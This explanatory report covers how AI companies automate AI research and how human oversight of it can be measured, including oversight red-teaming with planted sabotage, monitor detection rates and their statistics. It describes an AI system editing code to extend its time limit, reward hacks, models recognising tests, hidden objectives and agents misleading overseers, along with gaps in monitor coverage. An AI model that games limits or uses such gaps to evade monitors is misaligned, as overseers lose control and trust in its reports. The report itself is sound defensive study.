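# Measuring Human Oversight of AI-Driven AI Research

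## How AI systems take part in building AI

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now use their existing models for much of the work of building the next ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for everything from asking a model for hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers that run the whole process. By July 2025 the leading companies were between these extremes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from an expert workshop held that month that company researchers were already using new models in their own work, often before the public could.

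People at these companies are still responsible for the result. Assessing whether they understand and can control it first requires knowing what the work consists of and where people are involved.

### The stages of AI research

Most AI research follows a cycle. Someone has an idea for improving a model, such as a different way of filtering the text it learns from. They design an experiment to test the idea, write the code and run it. This often means training a model, in which a program feeds the model examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. Then they analyse the results and decide whether the idea goes into the company's next big training run. Researchers divide this cycle differently. Chan and colleagues count coding as part of designing an experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses six phases from the research group Epoch AI (decide, design,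 build, run, analyse, communicate). Toner and colleagues divide the work by job, into the discovery tasks of research scientists and the coding tasks of research engineers, and add that there is little data behind any such breakdown.

Choosing what to work on is the task companies delegate least to AI. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and very little of what the company's coding agents write is high-level planning. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing code or launching experiments, with little human input between steps.) Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that includes internal data, also reports large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals.

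The gap may be closing for smaller choices. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64%. The staff deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice could have been better, so the test cannot show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The rise from one model to the next is more informative, though a Claude model did the judging.

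Once someone has chosen the problem, agents can design the experiments too. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings, and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

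Writing code is the most familiar of these uses. In January 2026 it was the main work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. Some of the jobs are very large. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A company employee at the 2025 workshop said he had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

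Running an experiment can involve keeping a training job going across many machines, and agents now do a good deal of this work. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude isolated the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This saves time, but it also gives people one less chance to hear about each other's problems. An Anthropic employee similarly says that each small favour between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness".

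At the analysis stage, AI systems draw graphs and look for patterns across many runs. They also do much of the grading. Toner and colleagues describe a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large language model evaluates AI output that a person would once have had to assess. Companies use it at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems. A table of results may therefore contain one model's assessments of another model's work.

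### One change, from request to merge

A hypothetical case helps show where people are involved. A researcher's training run stalls whenever the program that feeds it text reaches a damaged file, and she wants the program to skip such files.

1. She types two sentences to an agent, which replies with a short plan. She could read the plan closely here and ask how the agent intends to recognise a damaged file.
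2. The agent works for forty minutes. It opens files, edits code, runs commands and starts a second agent to write tests. All of this goes into a log, the transcript. She could follow the log as it grows, but she has three other agents running.
3. A monitor reads the agent's actions. A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that flags or blocks some of what an agent does. Anthropic runs one that checks actions before they take effect and another that goes through them afterwards. A person could look at whatever the monitor flags, and in this case it flags nothing.
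4. The agent launches a short test run and reports that it finished without stalling. She could open the raw output and check how many files the program skipped.
5. The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that others can review before the company merges it. It consists of the lines to remove, the lines to add and a summary. An automated reviewer reads it first, as happens at Anthropic, where Claude looks through proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Then a colleague reads it and approves it. This is code review, the step that exists so that a second person looks.
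6. The change merges, and the next large training run uses it. Someone could still look at the run's logs, or test the finished model for odd weaknesses.

Suppose the agent's check for damage also rejects files in an older text format, and most of the company's Thai text is in that format. The program gives no error message, and the test run used English files. The monitor doesn't flag the skipped files because skipping a file isn't a dangerous action. The colleague saw thirty tidy lines that matched their summary. Months later, the company has a model that is unusually bad at Thai and nobody knows why.

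This was an honest error, but an agent acting against its instructions could have written the same thirty lines. The term "undesired behaviour" covers both cases. It means anything an AI system does in research work that its overseers would reject if they understood it.

### How much of the work companies delegate

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google, from its parent company Alphabet. That figure covers Google's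 software in general, of which AI research is only a part.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers more than coding, as part of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated its research work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level".

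| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement (AL0) up to help that falls short of collaboration | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | at least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
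| AL5 | AI identifies the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement | none in any area measured |

The AL3 and lowest rows follow by subtraction from the company's statement that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. In February 2026 the share at AL4 was under 1%. Moving a task from AL3 to AL4 is largely a change in what the person does, from directing parts of it to supervising the whole. The index also depends on what people wrote down, so work that leaves few traces in Slack or documents may be hard to rate. Anthropic plans to keep publishing the figures and to let outside evaluators monitor them, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

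OpenAI measures its agents' work by running time. As of mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday and notes that this includes agents that other agents start. One person running four agents for a little over six hours each would reach that figure.

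The number does not measure output, because an agent that spends an afternoon on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff, and its records cover most but not all use of coding agents. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

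These figures all come from the companies themselves. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and an outside assessment in November only partly changed this. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

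Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to achieve it. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

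### Delegation and oversight

Even if these numbers were perfectly accurate, they would measure delegation or speed, not oversight, which roughly means understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. The definition of the AL4 rating, for example, already includes a human supervisor, so the 26% figure presupposes supervision. A task gets the same rating whether the supervisor reads every line or glances at a summary. Similarly, Claude's share of merged code is the same whether reviewers study the changes or approve them with little scrutiny.

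Reviewers may not always be able to study the code that AI systems write. Anthropic warned that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company. One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is more worrying than a bottleneck, where people are at least still trying to read the code.

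A company in this position will usually have records of its checks. In the invented case of the skipped files, the records would show that the monitor read the agent's actions, the tests passed, and an automated reviewer and a colleague both approved the change, yet the Thai text would still be missing. Even large yearly totals of such records would establish only that checks took place. A company can find out whether its checks work only by measuring oversight itself, for instance by testing how often they catch a fault that somebody already knows is there.

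## What oversight requires: understanding and informed control

A company that wants to measure oversight has to define it first. According to Chan and colleagues, an actor has oversight of the AI research process to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to produce the outputs they want, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. This definition combines a state, understanding, with an activity, control. It also makes oversight a matter of degree, so an engineer may have a lot of it over one experiment and hardly any over another running at the same time.

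### Four combinations

People can have either part of oversight without the other. In the invented case of the skipped files, an agent wrote a check for damaged files that also discarded most of a company's Thai text. Several people were involved between that change and the finished model, and their understanding of the change and control over it could have been quite different.

Suppose the researcher who requested the change asks the agent how it recognises a damaged file. From the answer, she realises that files in the older format would fail the check, and she has the agent rewrite the check before the merge. She understands the change and can alter it, so she has oversight of it in the full sense.

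Now suppose she misses the problem, and a colleague who looks after the Thai data finds it after the training run has begun. He knows what is going wrong, but he has no authority to stop the run and nobody answers his messages. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls someone like this a mere observer. It also rules out "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option is still a real one, though. The colleague would have control if he could stop the run, even if that meant losing a week's computing.

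Losing control may also affect understanding, or at least people's sense of it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

By contrast, the colleague who approved the pull request could have blocked the merge with one click, but he didn't know what the check did to older files. Power without understanding is easy to mistake for real oversight because the approval is recorded whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

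A person can also have neither. One agent could start a second agent that makes the change, and an automated reviewer could approve it without the head of the team hearing about it. She may still have to answer for the model. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

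### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight a company needs oversight demand, and it depends on what the company's AI systems are doing. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide oversight, including expertise, reviewers' time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight the company achieves. The definition uses achieved oversight rather than capacity because a company can have able reviewers and not use them, whether to save money or through negligence.

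A hypothetical example shows why it helps to keep these quantities separate. Suppose a team produces 12 changes a day that deserve proper study, and its reviewers study 10 of them. Agents then increase the number of such changes eightfold, to 96, while new tools let the reviewers study 30. Capacity has tripled, but the number of unstudied changes has risen from 2 to 66. If the reviewers tire and study only 15, the number of unstudied changes rises to 81, even though their capacity is still 30.

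In practice, nobody can measure demand for oversight this precisely. Oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much expense and delay to accept. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether demand is rising or falling and do not try to determine its absolute level.

Automation can narrow the gap. Agents that take over routine coding leave researchers more time for checking, though the researchers may spend that time making models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight again. Agents also produce far more extensive logs than human colleagues do, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which its staff would not tolerate for themselves. AI tools can help with reviewing, and more capable systems might also make fewer mistakes than people.

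Other changes could make oversight harder. Agents produce more work per hour, and their errors may be harder to notice. Their results might rest on mathematics that is new to everyone. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and faster progress can raise the stakes of each decision. Researchers who no longer do hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge of their systems needed to spot errors. This last effect is especially worrying because it makes the remedies less effective. For example, a tool that highlights suspicious code doesn't help much if the reviewer has forgotten what the code is for.

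Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, so it was not possible to say which set of effects was stronger.

### Why approval without understanding falls short

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". This sounds like rhetoric, but an argument for it can be laid out in steps:

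1. Oversight has a purpose, which is to get the process to produce what people want. Sterz and colleagues take its main purpose to be reducing risk and judge its effectiveness by that.
2. A check serves this purpose only if its outcome depends on the work. The reviewer has to be more likely to block a faulty change than a sound one.
3. That difference has to come from something the reviewer knows. They might have read the code, seen a test result or learned how reliable the system that wrote it is.
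4. A reviewer who can't follow the change, and has no other evidence about it, knows nothing of this kind. They would approve the sound version and the faulty version alike.
5. Their approval therefore leaves the chance of a fault exactly where it was.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 changes are faulty. If a reviewer approves everything, 5% of the approved changes are faulty. A second reviewer who blocks half of the faulty changes and nothing else approves 97.5 changes, of which 2.5, or about 2.6%, are faulty. The second reviewer nearly halves the share of approved changes that are faulty, but the two approval rates, 100% and 97.5%, look much the same in a yearly report.

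An approval step may have other uses, such as slowing an agent down or giving somebody a chance to look, but these depend on somebody looking. The argument is weakest in its fourth step, at the words "no other evidence". A reviewer who hasn't read the code may still have other evidence of whether the work is good, and much of the disagreement about oversight is over how much reviewers can rely on such evidence.

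### Why reviewers may be unable to follow the work

Reviewers may fail to understand through no fault of their own. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controls do the work and a person watches in case they fail. Designers install the controls because they do the job better than the person, then ask the person to check that the controls are doing it well. A computer can make fully specified decisions faster than the operator and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge, at what Bainbridge calls a "meta-level", whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it's unclear how the operator can judge even that, and Bainbridge calls the task impossible.

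Bainbridge also describes how operators forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. AI companies may now be in a similar position, since many people supervising coding agents learned their trade before such agents existed.

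Giving people a routine to keep them attentive may not work either. Plants had operators write readings in a log, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could similarly approve pull requests without noticing what is in them.

The comparison with AI research isn't exact, because a reviewer can spend all afternoon on a pull request, while a chemical process keeps changing as the operator thinks. Reviewing eighty changes a day might still be impossible in Bainbridge's sense, even though reviewing one is not. Her remedy would apply in both settings. If a person must monitor the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. For an AI company, that would mean giving up some of the speed it adopted agents to gain.

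Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs four things. Two of them, causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference) and epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), correspond roughly to the two parts of Chan and colleagues' definition. The other two are about the person. Overseers need self-control, including the ability to stay attentive. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars will start thinking about something else when nothing happens. Overseers also need fitting intentions, which role conflicts can undermine. Their example is a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the hiring software. A researcher has a similar conflict if she reviews the agent's work on her own project and badly wants a positive result.

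Passi and Singh propose four components of their own, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary lab tasks: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Separating knowledge from observation is useful because a researcher may know a model's habits well and still not know what it did on a given day. Finding out can take a lot of work. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east.

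In the systems Passi and Singh observed, agent developers mostly provide ways to intervene, and sometimes to control, and pay less attention to knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The evidence comes from a small number of settings, but it suggests that the tools themselves may push people towards having power over agents without understanding what the agents do.

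### The case for judging by results

There is a serious case against asking for so much understanding, because programmers already depend on code they never read. A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions, which hardly anyone looks at. Chan and colleagues make this comparison, noting that higher-level languages let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly, a language close to the machine's own, and that the software still behaves roughly as they intended. Compilers have rare and sometimes subtle bugs, but nobody concludes that programmers have lost control of their programs. Perhaps plain English is the next higher-level language, and people will stop reading AI-written code for the same reason they don't read compiler output.

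Having people read the work may even slow research down. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training setup for a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had overlooked, including some that interact in ways a person would easily miss. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves as the bottleneck wherever an objective measure exists, and that many of them trust their own intuition too much. He expects the approach to grow, and Fortune (2026) quotes his description of a swarm of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

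If the score measures what the researcher wants, a model that scores higher is better even if no one can explain its settings. A researcher who insists on understanding every adjustment would reject some good ones and delay the rest.

A related proposal is for humans to look only at exceptions. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". According to Bodkin and colleagues, who quote him, he places Anthropic one stage short of this and moving towards it. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organising software development around AI, likewise recommends layers of review by agents, with human review reserved for regulated and critical code.

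Reviewing by exception can be good oversight. A team that can properly study thirty changes a day might do better to study the thirty most important ones than to skim ninety-six. Sterz and colleagues say that preselecting what a person reviews can improve oversight, because the person may then understand the remaining items better. Managers have long worked this way with human staff, and few people think the head of a laboratory must read every line her researchers write.

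Some people at the companies have already largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. He thinks human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research.

### When results are enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to test these arguments in an essay about automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output from evaluation that focuses on the process behind it. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could check its claims, or could look at who wrote it and how they wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and evidence about the process matters more as checks on the output get weaker.

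How well people can check an output depends on the kind of work, and Carlsmith describes three kinds. In "number go up" domains, there is a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In what he calls normal science, people run experiments and interpret the results, and they have a fairly good record of telling sound work from unsound. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they may never resolve their disagreements.

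Karpathy's overnight run is of the first kind, and his advice seems right for that kind of work. He doubts that the gains will carry over smoothly to less measurable work. Carlsmith observes that research on making models more capable benefits a great deal from numerical scores, but also involves choosing between experiments and interpreting data. A company that applied Karpathy's advice to all of its research would therefore be extending it to work it may not suit.

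Even a numerical result can be misleading. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, one task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed the agent's method. The same procedure could give a badly wrong answer for a new set of flies.

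An agent can also reach a good result by breaking a rule that the score doesn't cover. When the company Sakana AI tested a system called The AI Scientist, some experiments ran past the time limit. The system should have made the experiments faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Compilers are also an imperfect comparison because a programmer's source code settles what the program should do, and a correct compiler preserves it. A two-sentence request to an agent leaves a lot unsettled. In the case of the skipped files, the researcher never said what "damaged" meant, so the agent decided. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. People can safely leave compiled code unread because they made the important decisions in the source code, whereas an agent makes some of those decisions in work that nobody reads.

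Monitoring by exception depends on flagging the right changes. Carlsmith allows that a fully automated research process could run ahead while people evaluate its work and step in only when they find a problem, but this is safe only if they can find the problems. Nothing flagged the missing Thai text, so a person who looked only at flagged changes would never have seen it. People who oversee by exception need to understand what the filter misses, even if they may not need to understand each change.

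This becomes harder in exploratory work. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, distinguishes research with a known destination from research with only a direction. When the destination is known, people can check whether the agents reached it. In exploratory research, people also have to judge which paths the agents took and which they ignored, because one unnoticed early error can invalidate everything that builds on it.

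People fill such gaps with human colleagues by using what they know about the person. Carlsmith notes that a researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. The head of a laboratory relies on such evidence when she leaves her staff's code unread. Equivalent evidence about an AI system is harder to get. It would have to show how the system behaves when nobody can check its output, and a system deliberately misleading its overseers could distort that evidence too.

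### How much understanding, and of what

The argument about approval therefore requires only that the people responsible know enough about the work that a fault that mattered would change their decision. What they need to know depends on the work, but the argument doesn't require anyone to read every line.

| Work | What results can settle | What someone still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code with an established compiler | Nearly everything | What the original code does |
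| Improving a reliable score | Whether the score improved | What the score leaves out, and how an agent could raise it improperly |
| Running an experiment that needs interpretation | Whether the findings hold up in further tests | The design, the choices the agent made, and how the conclusion follows from the data |
| Choosing a research direction | Very little until much later | The reasoning itself, and how far to trust the system that produced it |

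In every row, the person also has to know what they could do about a problem and what would happen if they did it. Sterz and colleagues include this in epistemic access, which requires only that overseers know enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. They deliberately leave "enough" vague because it varies with the setting. Overseeing a throwaway graph requires less knowledge than overseeing a change that will affect the company's next large training run. Others want a firmer line, and proposals include a minimum threshold of understanding and audits that test whether people meet it.

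Bodkin and colleagues would accept a team in which some responsible human understands each key aspect of the work, so no one person has to understand everything. They ask for a thorough understanding of the work's design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it, and for good familiarity with the findings. They sensibly don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field as a whole can explain.

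By this standard, the reviewer of the thirty lines needed to know, or find out from a colleague, that the company kept text in more than one format, and then to ask what the new check did with each format. He didn't need to know how a model learns Thai.

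## Testing oversight with planted misbehaviour

A company can test its checks by planting misbehaviour and measuring how much of it they catch. Chan and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming. Staff tell an AI system to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating evaluation results or inserting a backdoor (a hidden weakness that someone can exploit later). Staff know what they planted, so they can compare it with what the company's oversight found.

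Tests with planted misbehaviour produce a detection rate, the share of known bad actions that oversight catches. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting it overall and by type of task.

### Running a test

The test needs a sandbox, which is a closed copy of the company's research systems where an agent can do no real damage. It also needs a model that staff have instructed or trained to attempt the misbehaviour. The sandbox has to log every attempt and every detection so that staff can match them. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such a test as low to moderate. Some related evaluations exist, but they may not resemble the way a particular company works, so each company would have to build much of the test itself.

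Staff could turn the invented case of the skipped files into a test by telling an agent to discard the Thai text from copies of the data. The usual monitor would read the agent's actions, and a colleague would receive the pull request. The log would show whether either of them stopped the change before it was merged.

Staff have to decide how to count results before they start. Suppose they give the model the instruction 60 times. It refuses or gives up 20 times and makes 40 real attempts, of which oversight catches 37. The detection rate is 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. Reporting that 57 of 60 cases, or 95%, ended safely would include the 20 cases in which oversight had nothing to catch. It can also be unclear what counts as a detection. A reviewer who sends a change back because of a badly named variable has stopped the misbehaviour without noticing it, and might miss the same misbehaviour if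 the variable were well named.

Staff also need to report the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate. A monitor that flags everything catches 100% of the planted cases but is useless, because people will soon ignore it. Staff can measure false alarms by mixing in harmless changes and recording how many the monitor flags or the reviewers reject.

### The monitor, the reviewer or both

Companies have several layers of checking. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has separate entries for informal monitoring during ordinary use, automatic monitoring of Claude Code, monitoring of pull requests and security monitoring. A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing which layers the test included.

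| Where the planted case enters | What the test exercises | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Staff give the monitor a transcript that contains misbehaviour | The monitor | Whether anyone would act on its flag |
| Staff give a reviewer a pull request that contains a fault | The human reviewer | Whether the monitor would have caught it earlier |
| An agent misbehaves in a full copy of the research systems | The monitor, the reviewer and the handover between them | Which of them failed, unless the log covers each step |

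METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of the monitor alone. METR gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one, and had another model review their actions and flag any agent pursuing something extra. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular pair of models, and a company that gives its researchers a new agent should repeat the test.

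The detection rate of a whole oversight system can't be calculated from the rates of its parts alone. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of planted cases and reviewers, working separately, catch 50% of the same cases. If their misses are unrelated, 10% of cases get past both and the combined rate is 90%. If the reviewers catch only cases that the monitor also catches, the combined rate is still 80%. If they catch every case the monitor misses, it is 100%. These rates apply only if a flag stops the change. If a flag only alerts a person, and people wrongly dismiss a quarter of the correct flags, the monitor's rate falls from 80% to 60%.

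Even a test of the whole system can miss gaps in what the system covers. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access by its models but left out a set in which staff later found another incident. Planting cases among the transcripts a monitor already reads would not expose such a gap.

Chan and colleagues treat the detection rate as a measure of oversight capacity. It doesn't quite measure achieved oversight, because the experiment is controlled. The hypothetical reviewers who could study 30 changes a day but normally studied only 15 might well study as many as they could during a test week.

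### How much sixty cases can show

If oversight catches 57 of 60 planted cases, the detection rate is 95%. The true rate, which the company would find by testing a huge number of similar cases, could be higher or lower, since another 60 cases might give a slightly different result. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 57 out of 60, Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval from about 86% to 98%, so the company might be missing anywhere from 2% to 14% of cases.

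A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is 5%, the chance of catching any one case is 0.95, and the chance of catching all 60 is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 0.046. A company with that miss rate would therefore still get a perfect score in about one of every 22 tests. By the "rule of three", the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* cases without a miss, which is 5% for 60 cases. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

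Breaking the result down by type of task makes the samples smaller still. If the 60 cases were 15 each of four types, and all three misses were of the same type, the detection rate for that type would be 12 out of 15, or 80%, with an interval from about 55% to 93%. If the misses had fallen at random, all three would have landed in one type about 5% of the time. This looks like a real weakness, but staff should run more cases of that type before relying on this finding. The overall detection rate outside the test would also depend on how common that type is there. If it made up 70% of real misbehaviour, instead of a quarter as in the test, the same results would imply an overall rate of 86%.

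These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but they often won't be, because writing six scripts and producing ten variations of each is much easier than writing 60 different scripts. If the variations of a script always get the same result, catching all 60 counts as only six successes, and a true miss rate near 40% is still possible. A company that publishes a rate should also publish how many distinct cases it used.

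### Published results in 2026

Few detection rates have been published. One comes from Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested a key component of the system that monitored the model's training on realistic examples of reward hacks, which are ways for a model to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The component detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue.

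That result is encouraging, but it covers only part of one automated system. A reward hack counted as detected if the component flagged it often enough, which makes sense in training, where the same hack can appear repeatedly. But an agent may sabotage an important experiment only once, so for sabotage the relevant figure is the chance of catching a single act. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without the number of hacks tested. Detecting 9 out of 10 would give a confidence interval from about 60% to 98%, while detecting 90 out of 100 would give one from 83% to 94%.

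Outsiders have tested the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR published summaries of two three-week exercises, in March and October 2026, and reported new vulnerabilities at each company. The summaries don't include detection rates. A search for weaknesses can prove that some exist, but the number found depends on how long and how cleverly people look.

Shared test material would make monitors easier to compare. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions a dataset of misbehaviour by AI systems that the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, has used to test how reliably different monitors detect problems. But a shared dataset can't show how well a monitor works inside a particular company, so it complements the company's own tests.

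Red-teaming can also distort other statistics. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from red-teaming. Companies need to label their planted cases so that they don't count them as real misbehaviour.

Chan and colleagues expect organisations with strong detection rates to be more willing to share them, and consider overall rates less sensitive than breakdowns, which could reveal specific ways to attack. Readers are therefore most likely to see a good overall rate, although a breakdown would tell them more. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Chan and colleagues set no clear threshold at which automation has gone too far, so a company that measured an 80% detection rate would still have to decide whether to change anything.

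### Misbehaviour on request

A detection rate doesn't show how often models misbehave without being told to. A company that catches 95% of planted sabotage could have no real sabotage or a great deal of it. Instructions may also produce kinds of misbehaviour that would never come up in normal use, as Chan and colleagues note, in which case the test measures how well oversight catches the wrong things. METR's dataset is useful here because it contains both natural and prompted misbehaviour. If monitors catch much less of the natural kind, tests based on prompting are too easy.

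An agent may also recognise the sandbox as a test. Anthropic found signs in some of its own audits that a model knew it was being evaluated, and warned that this knowledge may change how a model behaves. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Test recognition is a bigger problem for studies of whether models would misbehave at all, since in oversight red-teaming the model is told to misbehave. But if the agent sabotages an obviously fake experiment more crudely than it would a real one, the measured detection rate will be too high.

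Chan and colleagues point to a related design in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). A red team gives a language model a hidden objective, rather than instructions to misbehave, and blue teams try to detect it. As with planted sabotage, the organisers know the right answer and can score the investigators against it. But the investigators examine the model itself, whereas oversight red-teaming tests the checks on the model's work. A company might therefore have excellent auditors of this kind and still have reviewers who approve every pull request.

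Auditing exercises also produce few data points, because each hidden objective requires a specially prepared model. If several teams study the same model, their results show how easy that one objective is to find, but give little evidence about whether they would find another. Participants also have good reason to think there is something to find, which is rarely true of someone reviewing dozens of pull requests a day.

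### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target.

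This may just be a habit people form in laboratory experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it too quickly. Professionals doing work that matters, at their own pace, might not have this problem.

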